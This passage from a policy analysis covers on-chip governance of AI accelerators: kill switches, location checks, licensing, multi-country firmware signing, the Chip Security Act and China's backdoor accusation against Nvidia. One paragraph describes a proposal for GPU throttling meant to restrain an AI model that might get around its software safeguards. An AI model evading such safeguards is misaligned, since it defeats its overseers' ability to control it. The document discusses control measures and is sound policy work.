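Puschner and colleagues and Dorschel and colleagues both assume that the original design can be trusted. If the designer, or the seller of a purchased block, put in a trojan or made a harmful mistake, the finished chip will still match its layout. Inspection under a microscope would not have revealed Clipper's short checksum or the gap in Intel's start-up code, because both were part of the design. For the same reason, letting inspectors take Nvidia's chips apart would not fully meet China's demand for proof that they have no backdoor.

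Finding such faults requires studying the design itself, as the auditors Petrie also proposes would do. An open design lets many people inspect it, and a small one gives them a realistic chance of understanding all of it. Mathematical proof can go further, as El-Hadedy showed for the part of his gate that releases jobs. But a proof covers only the properties someone thought to state. It might show that a block never accepts an unsigned licence, but not that the rest of the chip has no other way to run or stop.

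Confirming that a chip matches its design also doesn't guarantee what its firmware will do. If the manufacturer can sign new firmware after the inspection, it can change the chip's behaviour without changing the circuits. Owners could reduce this risk by insisting on public source code and checking that each update matches it.

Copied keys are even harder to rule out. Flashbots points out that when a manufacturer generates a chip's private key on an outside computer and loads it into the chip, it can keep a copy, and the chip will look the same. Having the chip generate its own key would be safer, but inspectors would then have to check the random-number generator, and Becker and colleagues weakened one without making it fail a test. Petrie's main licence block avoids the problem because it holds no private key, but reporting schemes would still face it.

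## Who controls the switch: surveillance, coercion and foreign trust

The party that legitimately controls the switch can misuse it even if the chip contains exactly what its maker published, nobody has stolen a key and the licensing servers never fail. Better engineering does not remove this objection and may strengthen it, because a switch that nobody can evade gives its holder more power. The misuse could take four forms, any of which could harm the Malaysian cloud provider from the earlier examples.

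| Harm | What it could mean for the provider | What makes it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of lawful work | A foreign agency learns where its chips are, how busy they are or what its customers train | Reports |
| Extension to new purposes | A feature sold as a defence against smuggling later decides which models it may host | Rules that someone can change after the sale |
| Pressure on a company or country | Washington withholds licences during a trade dispute with Malaysia | Limits and stops |
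| Loss of control over property | It needs permission to move, resell or keep using chips it has paid for | Any control the owner cannot switch off |

A design can prevent one harm and still allow another. A location check gives the authorities some information about the provider but cannot stop its chips. Offline licensing can stop the chips but reveals little about the provider. In Petrie's silicon design, a chip's licence requests reveal nothing about the work it is doing, though their frequency shows roughly how much work the provider is doing.

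Like O'Grady, the government-relations strategist Joseph Hoefer warns in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) that location checks could expose sensitive sites. This worry is serious for a defence ministry but smaller for most cloud providers, whose data centres are large and easy to find.

The Chip Security Act already gives some grounds for concern that on-chip controls could be put to new purposes. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips*, the bill as introduced would have required location tracking and authorised other, unspecified mechanisms to serve "any national security or foreign policy objective" that the commerce secretary approved. If that reading is right, further requirements could have followed the location check.

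### The trusted-computing dispute

The civil-liberties case against on-chip governance comes largely from individual writers such as Hoefer and from an older dispute about personal computers. In the early 2000s Microsoft, Intel, IBM and other companies promoted "trusted computing", which would put a small security chip in each PC. The chip would store a fingerprint of the hardware and software that had started up. It would release the keys to protected files only if the fingerprint matched an approved state, and it could certify that state to an outside company.

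Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, thought trusted computing would give "a huge amount of power" to whoever controlled the system. In *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003), he expected its uses to widen one step at a time. A well-intentioned police force would get an order to delete a pornographic picture of a child from every PC. Then someone suing for libel would get an order against a document, and eventually a dictator's secret police would delete everything a dissident had written.

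Anderson also foresaw the argument about kill switches and China. At a symposium in Berlin, he imagined a US president with two red buttons, one to launch missiles at China and the other to turn off all the PCs there. He asked which button the Chinese would fear more, and a heckler asked about the button for Europe.

Anderson's timetable was wrong. He thought that by 2008 PC owners might find the drawbacks of turning the feature off intolerable, but they can still install software of their choice. Many phones, tablets and game consoles did become locked in the way he feared. In Boing Boing's *The coming civil war over general purpose computing* (2012), the writer Cory Doctorow attributes this to the same kind of security chip. But he wanted one in his own computer, provided he could choose whose signatures it trusted.

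Seth Schoen of EFF made the more precise criticism in *Trusted Computing* (2003). He accepted that most of the new features would help owners, for instance by hiding passwords from viruses. He objected to remote attestation, writing that the design in effect treated the owner as an adversary. At the time, some banks said they required Microsoft's browser, but customers could use another one and have it pose as Microsoft's. Attestation would reveal which browser they were really using, so the bank could turn them away.

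Supporters replied that nobody would have to provide an attestation. Schoen answered that people would face enormous pressure to provide one if the services they needed required it. He later made a similar point to Intel about its own version of the technology, warning in *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8* (Schoen, 2003) that companies could use it to reduce owners' control even if owners had to opt in.

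Schoen's remedy was Owner Override, which would let an owner who was physically at the computer make it sign a false statement about its software. A bank could still detect a virus that had changed the software without the owner's knowledge, but it could not penalise the owner's own choices. Schoen acknowledged that this would rule out some uses, such as preventing cheating in online games and trusting calculations done on a stranger's computer. Princeton CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing* endorsed the idea as a way to keep most of the security benefits. According to Schoen's *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, the companies resisted it.

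Owner Override would defeat most on-chip governance. Someone who bought a smuggled chip could have it sign a statement that it was still in Malaysia. Regulators need chips whose owners can't falsify such statements, and that is the property Schoen wanted to remove. The override would suit only features that serve the owner, such as a check for tampering by an intruder.

A contributor to the 2003 debate (Stanford CIS, 2003) compared the override with regulation against misuse of attestation, and guessed that lawyers would prefer the regulation and technologists the override. For AI chips, only something like the regulation is available. The owner cannot have final control, so any protection has to come from limits on the authoriser.

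### China's accusation against the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules. The agency said that American AI experts had revealed mature tracking and remote-shutdown technology in Nvidia's chips, as TRT World (2025) reports. It told the company to explain the risk and submit supporting material. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", according to Fortune (2025).

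The agency did not name the experts, and CPO Magazine found no public evidence for the accusation. A reader of Schneier's blog quoted Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology at a consultancy, who was sceptical because the announcement gave so little detail. Another reader asked how a GPU that does not handle its computer's network connection could receive a shutdown command. The question is reasonable but does not rule out a kill switch, because a chip could also stop when a licence or certificate expired.

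The Chinese agency did, however, cite measures in a real congressional bill, the Chip Security Act, according to Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip*. The bill would require location checks in future chips, which is not evidence that the H20 already had them. If anything, it suggests that existing chips lacked the checks its sponsors wanted.

The timing made the accusation more awkward for Nvidia. The US government had blocked H20 sales in April and lifted the block only about two weeks before the summons. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reversal would keep China "addicted" to American technology, a remark that could worry Chinese officials even if they did not believe the chips contained a hidden circuit.

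Beijing also pressed Chinese AI companies to buy domestic processors, according to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*. The dispute then moved to the more powerful H200. Washington relaxed its licensing policy for that chip in January 2026. By May it had approved sales to about ten Chinese companies, but no chips had shipped. TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) attributes the delay to American export rules and Beijing's security concerns.

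Some of the chips eventually reached China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200 family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, but about 600,000 more were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping the chips to China but did not explain why.

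The Star's *Jensen Huang's return steadies Nvidia* (2026) reports that Chinese restrictions continued after Huang returned as chief executive later that month. The Cyberspace Administration is not known to have published any findings about the H20.

The accusation's effect on Nvidia's sales is hard to determine. AsiaOne attributes Beijing's restrictions to China's wish to depend less on American technology and does not mention backdoors. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, similarly cites experts who predict that American pressure could speed the move to domestic chips. China might well have restricted imports even if no one had mentioned kill switches. The suspicion seems to have mattered more to officials than to engineers, since Chinese companies bought Nvidia's chips when they could and smugglers' customers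 went to great trouble to get them.

### Why a false suspicion still costs money

A buyer does not need proof of a kill switch to avoid a chip. If *p* is the chance that someone will use a switch against the buyer, *L* is the resulting loss and *C* is the extra cost of using a rival's chips, the buyer should choose the rival when

*p* × *L* > *C*.

Fear of a shutdown does more damage to an American supplier as its rivals catch up. If a shutdown would cost a foreign company $5 billion and equivalent domestic chips would cost it an extra $200 million, a 4% chance of a shutdown is enough to justify switching. If the domestic chips improve and the extra cost falls to $50 million, a 1% chance is enough.

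Nvidia cannot reduce *p* to zero by denying that a switch exists, or even by letting buyers inspect its chips. A mandatory, published mechanism would confirm that the switch exists, and buyers would then have to judge whether the authoriser might use it. Buyers in Europe and South-East Asia would have to make the same judgement, and Nvidia has more to lose there if China is closing its market anyway.

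### Rules that the chip enforces itself

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) are the fullest attempt to answer these objections. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* presents them as a substitute for a trusted third party, which rival states find very hard to agree on. The design uses the sealed, open-source security processor that Petrie and his co-authors proposed in 2024.

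In the version meant for a treaty, the participating states agree on rules and sign firmware that contains them. The rules might forbid training above a certain amount of computation unless the model passes a safety test. The owner installs the firmware, and the processor blocks any work that breaks the rules. After perhaps three months the firmware expires, and the chip stops unless the owner installs a newly signed version.

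A chip that can enforce a limit on training by itself does not have to send a regulator data about what is being trained, which is a good answer to the fear of monitoring. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) say that the processor would never "phone home" without the owner's permission, and that a data centre could use it with no outside connection.

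Some rules are much harder to enforce this way. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, concede that misuse often depends on what people do with a result, which a chip cannot detect. They expect states would still need some reports and fairly intrusive checks. Owners would always know what they were reporting and could refuse, but states that refused to prove their compliance would face retaliation from the others. Schoen's reply to the promise of voluntary attestation also applies here.

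Petrie and colleagues admit that the technology could in principle make mass surveillance and control more efficient. They add that a determined government could achieve much the same by selling chips only to licensed cloud providers and ordering them to watch their customers. This is true, but such a government would need the cooperation of many companies, any of which might object or leak the order, whereas a rule inside the chip requires fewer people to cooperate.

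The designers would also put the mechanism only in data-centre chips, not in phones or laptops. This protects much of private life but less of what people do with AI, because the largest models run in data centres. Aarne and Petrie want a guaranteed minimum of free computation partly so that nobody could universally censor small models, but large models would not have the same protection.

### What several countries' signatures can prevent

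Requiring several countries to sign protects against theft of a key and also prevents any single state from imposing a rule that serves only its own interests. In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, every member of a small group of major states or blocs, called approvers, must sign each new set of rules.

As with jointly signed licences, one approver could shut down the chips by refusing to sign, because the chips stop when their firmware expires. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let fewer approvers extend the current version than are needed to approve a new rule. With three approvers, all of whom must sign any new rule, the choice of how many can extend the current version works out as follows.

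| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | Who can stop the chips by refusing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Any one approver | One state can hold everyone hostage |
| Two | Any two together | Two states can threaten the third |
| One | Only all three together | One state can secretly keep its own chips on old, looser rules |

If *j* of *n* approvers must sign an extension, any *n* − *j* + 1 of them can stop the chips by refusing, so owners who fear coercion should prefer a small *j*. Aarne and Petrie suggest detecting secret extensions by having chips report which firmware they run, but a state could claim that some of its chips had been lost. They also suggest hardware that would stop an approver from signing conflicting versions, but leave the details to further research.

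States could adopt new rules without requiring unanimity. Aarne and Petrie warn that a majority might then slow a type of chip or model used mainly by one country, or pressure a leading country to share its technology. If a rule needs seven votes out of ten, a country needs four votes to be sure of blocking it. Their formula gives three, but the other seven votes could still pass the rule. Large countries would probably insist on a veto, while smaller countries such as Malaysia might have to share one.

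Aarne and Petrie also consider putting two security processors in each device, one from each of two rival blocs. The device would lock if their outputs did not match, so a hidden instruction in one processor could not authorise forbidden work. This defends well against cheating but poorly against sabotage, because either bloc could stop the device by making its own processor give the wrong output.

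If only the owner's government can license individual chips, that government gains substantial power over companies and people it dislikes. Aarne and Petrie propose accepting a licence from any one of several major states. A dissident's cloud provider could then seek a licence from a foreign government, but a smuggler could also seek one from a friendly government.

### Public logs and appeals

A public log would make abuse easier to detect. The authoriser could publish each stop command, with its date and legal basis, in a record that nobody can alter unnoticed, and chips could reject any command that was not in the log. This works less well for licences, because an authoriser can stop a chip by not answering a licence request. The log would also have to include owners' requests, to show which went unanswered. Publishing them could reveal how many chips a company has and how heavily it uses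 them, although the log could replace company names with codes that only an auditor could match to the names.

An owner also needs someone independent to appeal to, and enough time to appeal. Renewing licences early would provide a few days, which may be enough to correct a mistaken stock count but probably not to challenge a deliberate decision in court. The chips could instead stay licensed until the appeal is over, except in a defined emergency. A few more weeks of use would do only modest harm to export controls. But a government that wanted to put pressure on a foreign company could declare an emergency, and the Malaysian provider might have to fight the case in that government's courts.

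### Whether programmable rules reduce abuse

FlexHEG's flexibility makes it easier to extend to new purposes. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo that sketches the idea, calls for "maximum flexibility for the decision-makers" without new hardware. Its examples include limits on the size of training runs and datasets, proof that a developer has not used certain data or training methods, compulsory safety tests and licences for large computations. If chips had only a fixed limit on connections between them, a government that wanted to ban certain training data instead would have to replace the chips. With FlexHEG, it would need only new firmware and the required signatures.

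Flexibility also has advantages for owners. The people who sign updates could repair a flawed rule or relax one that proved unnecessary, while a fixed limit would stay in place for the life of the chip. A rule aimed narrowly at dangerous training might also disrupt lawful work less than a crude limit on computing power would. These benefits depend on the signers, who could also tighten the rules.

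FlexHEG's designers propose several technical limits on future rules. One is a ratchet, which allows rules only to become more permissive. The simplest version lets owners decline updates, but then nobody can make them install a security fix. Another is a permanent baseline that owners can return to, such as unrestricted use of any small cluster. Aarne and Petrie compare this baseline to a bill of rights. It would be the strongest protection against both coercion and new purposes, but they expect it to be very difficult to build into early versions.

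The physical safeguards also reduce the owner's control. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* would keep the tamper detector separate from the security processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely, which removes one possible kill switch. However, the 2024 memo suggests nanothermite, an incendiary material, as one way to destroy a tampered chip. In one version, the nanothermite would ignite if the safety circuit lost power, so the chip would need batteries or a power supply even during shipping. An owner who had broken no rule could therefore lose an expensive chip because a battery went flat.

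Who controls the chips depends on the order in which governments adopt the technology as well as on its design. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* expects demand for better model security and US export controls to drive early development, with international control coming later. Until then, the US government or an American company could hold the keys alone, and it would have to give up some of its power before the multi-country safeguards could work. Aarne and Petrie's verification-only agreements avoid much of this problem because they give nobody a new way to stop or restrict a chip. They also think such agreements would probably be more stable, since a state that caught another cheating could respond at once without first unlocking its own chips.

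## Narrow mechanisms: location checks, inspections and performance limits

Some proposals avoid most of the dangers of a kill switch by only checking where a chip is, or by limiting what it can do without shutting it down. If a thief stole the keys to a location-checking system, or an official misused it, the Malaysian cloud provider's chips would keep working. But a regulator would also have no way to stop a chip that had gone missing. The Chip Security Act, the main US bill on the subject, has moved towards this narrower approach since May 2025.

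### Four measures short of a kill switch

A location check relies on the speed of light. If a chip takes *t* seconds to answer a server, its distance *d* from that server in kilometres is at most

*d* = 300,000 × *t* / 2.

The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 13 milliseconds cannot be on Hainan or the Chinese mainland. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from Singapore, could respond over optical fibre in about 3 milliseconds plus network equipment delays, so it should pass easily. The check is harder near a border: to show that it is not in China, a chip in Hanoi, about 130 kilometres from the Chinese border, would have to respond to a server in the same city in under 0.9 milliseconds. TechSpot cites a former engineer, Tim Fist, who expects the method to be accurate to the country level. Dorsey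 (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, points to demonstrations on Nvidia's H100.

A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, provided nobody has copied its key, because a cheat can delay a reply but cannot speed one up. A slow reply may just mean that the network was busy.

Audits and company declarations need no change to the chip. The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act would accept periodic inspections at the customer's premises. It would also accept a company's periodic statements that it can account for all its chips, if the company has US headquarters or the commerce secretary considers it reliable. (The bill calls these statements attestations, but they come from companies, not chips.) A company with US headquarters would have to show that it keeps secure control of the chips, including during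 repair and disposal. Inspections can be quite cheap because an inspector needs to check only a sample. If 5% of a customer's chips are missing, an inspector who picks 59 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips has a 95% chance of discovering the loss.

In inspections, timing matters more than sample size. In a blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or short-notice, so a cheat could prepare for them. The objection is sound. A surprise second visit would have exposed the smuggler in CNAS's example, who shipped the chips to China after the inspectors had seen them.

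Caps on the speed of links between chips would make large training runs impractical. Suppose each chip calculates for five seconds in every step of a run and then has to send 40 gigabytes of results. An H100's direct links can carry several hundred gigabytes a second, so sending the results takes about a tenth of a second. With a cap of one gigabyte a second, it would take 40 seconds, and the chip would be idle almost 90% of the time. The cap would barely slow a chip that runs a finished model within a small group. RAND's 2024 report suggested closed groups of chips, which are a fixed version of the cap. Developers could weaken either kind of cap by finding training methods that exchange results less often.

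Graded throttling slows a chip by an adjustable amount. Ma and Forzani's July 2026 proposal describes four controls on a GPU's memory. Three act on the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that the whole chip shares, and the fourth limits access to the smaller memories inside the chip's cores. In simulations, cutting the cache to an eighth of its size slowed a language model's reading of a prompt by up to 80% but had almost no effect on how fast it wrote the answer. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly mainly slowed the writing instead. After a change, the chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond. The controls would need fewer than about 10,000 extra one-bit storage circuits, a negligible number for a GPU.

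Ma and Forzani mainly want to restrain an AI model that might get around its software safeguards, though they also consider malicious people. They leave open what would trigger the slowdown. It could be a signed message from a trusted outside authority or a detector on the chip that assesses the model's behaviour, though the detector would require a better understanding of how models work.

### How these measures could still harm an owner

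| Measure | What could go wrong for an honest owner |
|---|---|
| Location check | Outsiders learn roughly where the chips are, or officials investigate a chip that never moved |
| Audit or company declaration | Outsiders learn how many chips the owner has and where it keeps them |
| Fixed cap on links | The owner can never combine the chips into a larger cluster |
| Adjustable cap on links | Somebody tightens the cap and halts large jobs |
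| Graded throttling | Somebody slows every chip that accepts the order |

Graded throttling can do nearly as much damage as a kill switch if an outsider can trigger it. An attacker who cut the speed of 100,000 chips by 80% would leave the owner with the computing power of 20,000, though the owner could still save work in progress and keep urgent jobs running. An adjustable cap carries a similar risk for anyone training a large model. A fixed cap is safer because an attacker has no command to forge.

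A location check adds software that communicates with an outside server, and a flaw in that software might let an intruder into the computer. Designers can reduce this risk by giving the software permission only to request a signed reply from the chip.

The more likely harm comes from people acting on a wrong result. An exporter might refuse further deliveries to the Malaysian provider because a network fault made its chips look too far away. The June 2026 text partly deals with this. It would let the Commerce Department require reports of failed checks, but only after allowing reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism.

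### The Chip Security Act from 2025 to 2026

The original bill went beyond the location tracking it is known for. AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation, reproduces the text. Within 180 days, the commerce secretary would have had to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. The secretary would also have had a year to study further mechanisms, including ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, a category that would include a kill switch.

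The text also confirms CPO Magazine's reading that these further mechanisms could serve almost any foreign policy objective. The bill provided that the secretary "shall" require any mechanism the secretary judged appropriate.

Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who sponsored the House version, offered a much-changed text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence act. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) differs from the original bill mainly in the following ways.

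| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification | Any mechanism that reliably shows whether someone has diverted the chip, including audits |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Later study | Tamper prevention, workload checks, ways to modify diverted chips | Tamper prevention and other ways to prevent unauthorised use |
| If the secretary approves a later mechanism | "Shall" require it | "May" require it |
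| Kill switch | No mention | No instruction to require one |

The June text says that nothing in it directs the secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip work only in permitted places.) It also does not direct the secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, or to apply any of the rules to chips in the United States. Another clause would let the secretary, after notifying Congress, waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness.

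The exemption for chips in the United States addresses part of O'Grady's worry about putting new weaknesses into American data centres. If the location check is software, a manufacturer can leave it off domestic machines. American companies' data centres abroad would still have to comply.

### Whether location checks would lead to a kill switch

Opponents can argue that a government with the power to require location checks will later use it to require a kill switch. The June text gives this argument some support. It does not direct the secretary to require a kill switch, but it does not forbid one either. A separate clause allows the secretary to require "enhanced" mechanisms after a study of tamper prevention and any other suitable method of preventing unauthorised use. A chip that refuses to run without a licence prevents unauthorised use, so a future secretary could claim that the law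 permitted a kill switch.

There is a good argument for the narrower reading. The enhancements are supposed to improve mechanisms that detect diversion, and a kill switch does not detect it. The secretary must also prioritise reducing cybersecurity risks. But a company might struggle to get a court to settle the question, because the amendment adopts the existing export-control law's limits on judicial review. Congress could remove most of the doubt by saying that nothing in the text *authorises* the secretary to require a kill switch, though other export-control powers would remain.

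The limit on hardware changes would not help, because it covers only location checks. Petrie's firmware version of offline licensing would need no physical change to chips that already have the necessary security features. The exemption for chips in the United States protects American owners but may make expansion easier elsewhere, because owners in countries such as Malaysia do not vote for members of Congress, and American owners would have less reason to object to rules that did not affect them.

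The best evidence that some lawmakers want to go further comes from the plans of Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the act. In 2025 Reuters reported that he was planning a bill to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. He now intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

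However, Foster already wanted operating licences before any location check became law, so the checks did not create the demand. He also thinks he needs another bill to get the licences. The Chip Security Act has so far moved away from a kill switch, dropping its study of ways to modify diverted chips and its open-ended reference to foreign policy.

Location checks would still make a later licensing scheme easier to set up. The June text would let the Commerce Department keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, and many chips might already be in regular contact with a server. A licensing authority would need a similar record and a way to deliver licences. The remaining step would be to add firmware that stops the chip when no licence arrives, which might take a willing manufacturer less than a year if Petrie's estimate is right. The main obstacle would be political, so chip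 owners would have to rely mainly on Congress and the Commerce Department to keep the limits.

### What the chip industry says it can do

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America, which cites an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

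Foster told the magazine in November that Nvidia had taken a different view in private. He said that when he discussed the technical measures with its representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this," but they never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

Foster has an interest in making his bill look practical, but he is a physicist who has designed chips, so he probably understood what he heard. Other evidence supports him on the basic question. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that chip-tracking technology was readily available, and developers have since demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s. The version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March also accepted inspections, which Nvidia already carries out.

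The association's word "untested" is easier to defend. A demonstration on a few chips with cooperative owners does not show that a location check will work on millions of chips, some of whose owners are trying to defeat it. Foster's account does not settle this either, since a company that can build a location check may not be able to make it resist smugglers.

Six companies that track international shipments of sensitive technology signed a letter supporting the bill, according to NBC News as quoted in Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. They argued that it would make American chip companies more competitive, while the chip industry's lobbyists say it would hold them back. The signatories also have money at stake, because a tracking requirement could bring business to companies that sell tracking.

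### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their GPUs across several data centres. The software checks the GPUs' health and integrity and collects data on their performance. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling. Less than a year later, Nvidia made the software compulsory for foreign neoclouds and presented it as an anti-smuggling tool.

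Neither Nvidia's announcement nor Martin's report on it describes any way for Fleet Intelligence to slow or disable a chip. The tool may still have one, or a later update could add one. But Nvidia has made the tool open source, so outsiders can examine the published code. Nvidia also signs its GPUs' firmware, which already gives it a more direct way to disable a chip than a monitoring program would.

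The requirement has limits as an anti-smuggling measure. It covers neoclouds, so a shell company that claimed to be some other kind of business might avoid it. A smuggler could also run the software until the chips left the building and then stop reporting. Nvidia would know something was wrong but not where the chips had gone. It plans to keep visiting customers' sites, which is still the best way to find out why a group of chips has stopped reporting.

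Honest customers will mostly notice the extra work. Rudometkin, the server supplier's sales executive, told Martin that Malaysian customers who had already passed proper screening now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" under the Commerce Department's November rules, and he worried that the rules could vilify a whole region. He was complaining about export licences, but a tool that proved where chips were could give officials a reason to approve honest buyers faster. The June text would have the Commerce Department consider relaxing the export rules for chips with security mechanisms.

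### The bill's path through the defence act

Congress passes a defence authorisation act almost every year, so lawmakers often try to attach other bills to it. Huizenga drafted such an amendment to the 2026 act in August 2025 (Huizenga, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*). The Chip Security Act was still pending in 2026.

His second attempt apparently never reached a vote in the House. The House Rules Committee limited members to amendments on an approved list. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists one amendment by Huizenga, on missile technology transfers to Australia and Britain. The House passed its defence act on 22 July 2026 by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate's version was stalled, according to MeriTalk.

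The Senate's version then became the Chip Security Act's best chance. In November the act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for inclusion in that version. Support for tighter controls was growing in both parties, and Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* suggested that such a bill might win enough votes to override a presidential veto.

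On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the first time for a group of bills that would further restrict chip sales to China. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, calls this a significant endorsement of measures that the committee's members want in the defence act. Rehman expected the final text in December. Until Congress publishes it, nobody can be sure that the June limits on kill switches will remain.

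### After a chip goes missing

If the act passes and a chip fails its location check, somebody will have to find out whether the cause is a network fault or a smuggler. If a million exported chips reported once a month and 0.1% failed for innocent reasons, officials or exporters would have 1,000 false alarms to resolve each month. Many would come from the same few sites, which would make them easier to resolve. But the checks would be of little use if nobody followed up the failures, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau has "extremely constrained resources", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

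Even a prompt investigation may come too late to recover the chips. Once they are in China, American officials cannot seize them, and they keep running. Officials can still prosecute intermediaries within their reach, and the exporter can refuse to sell the buyer any more chips. That refusal would hurt a company like Megaspeed, which bought chips in very large numbers, far more than a shell company that needed only one order.

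Exporters could limit the loss by delivering chips gradually. If CNAS's smuggler had received all 2,400 chips at once, a failed check would have revealed the theft too late for the exporter to withhold any of them. With monthly lots of 200 and a check before each new delivery, the exporter could have stopped after losing perhaps 200 or 400. Honest buyers would dislike the wait, so exporters might reserve gradual delivery for new customers.

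Detection of this kind could do a lot to enforce export controls, because smugglers need a continuing supply of new chips. It would be much less useful in an emergency. If a company were running a dangerous AI system, a location check would confirm where its chips were, but the authorities would still have to persuade the company to switch them off, or else cut the power or send in the police. If the data centre belonged to a hostile state, the authorities might have no peaceful way to stop the system.

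## Time, coverage and cost of putting governance features into chips

A mechanism for stopping dangerous AI work in an emergency helps only if the chips running that work have it. Even if engineers answered every security objection tomorrow, new hardware features would take years to design and more years to reach most of the world's AI chips. Chips that China makes for itself might never get them. Nobody has published a full estimate of the cost.

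### Software, firmware and silicon

| Route | Example | Time before first use | Could it reach chips already in service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Location check | About a year, going by Fleet Intelligence | Yes, if the owner runs it |
| Firmware | Offline licence | Up to a year, by Petrie's estimate | Yes, if the chip has the right security features and the owner installs the update |
| New silicon | Hardened security module | 18 months to four years, by CNAS's estimate | No |

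Only the software figure comes from experience. It is the time between Nvidia's announcement of Fleet Intelligence and the rule for overseas cloud providers reported in IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

The estimate of 18 months to four years for building the hardened module into silicon dates from January 2024 and assumes that leading chip companies do the work. No leading company is known to have started, so the full period still lies ahead. CNAS thought that developing and deploying its mechanisms would take months at best and more likely years.

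Product cycles could add to the wait. Nvidia began shipping its Rubin chips this year. In a 2026 report on whether Huawei can catch up with Nvidia, Epoch AI expects the next generation, Feynman, in 2028. Engineers settle a chip's layout long before it ships, so a feature that missed Feynman would probably have to wait for the generation after it. The one-year deadline in the June text of the Chip Security Act is therefore too short for a new chip, though it is realistic for location software or inspections.

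CNAS proposed starting with firmware licences on exports to places with a high risk of smuggling, rather than waiting for the hardened module. This is sensible, but it means the weakest version would have to resist smugglers for several years.

### Which mechanisms are ready

In April 2026, Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms, including several that don't involve the chip itself, into four tiers. Some appear in more than one tier because they have easier and harder versions.

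| Tier | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Products or working prototypes exist | Inspections, cloud billing records, power monitoring, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks in software, chip registries, attestation with today's enclaves |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Metering on the chip, off-switches, licences that hardware enforces |
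| Speculative | No clear way to build it | Limits on links between chips, approval of training runs by several parties |

None of the eight mechanisms in the top tier needs a new chip feature. A government can use them to supervise cloud companies on its own territory, but a treaty between rivals would need more. Ansari finds that the mechanisms most useful for a treaty, such as metering and off-switches, are among the least developed.

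These ratings are one researcher's reading of public documents, and Ansari notes that chip makers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. Some ratings are already out of date. For example, Nvidia's November rule has put location software into compulsory use, at least among customers willing to run it.

The low rating for limits on links between chips is also debatable. Ansari rates them low mainly because nobody has worked out which speed limit would stop the largest training runs while sparing other work, and because newer training methods need less communication. Those are good reasons to doubt that a limit would be useful, but they do not show that it would be harder to build than an off-switch.

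Lennart Heim, a researcher who has helped make the case for governing AI through computing power, has been cautious about hardware that enforces rules. In a 2024 paper, Heim, Girish Sastry and others called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven", as Ansari reports. They also warned that each year developers can reach a given level of performance with less computing power, on cheaper and more scattered machines. In separate work on cloud providers, Heim and colleagues judged that nobody could yet verify the details of a customer's work without seeing the customer's code or data.

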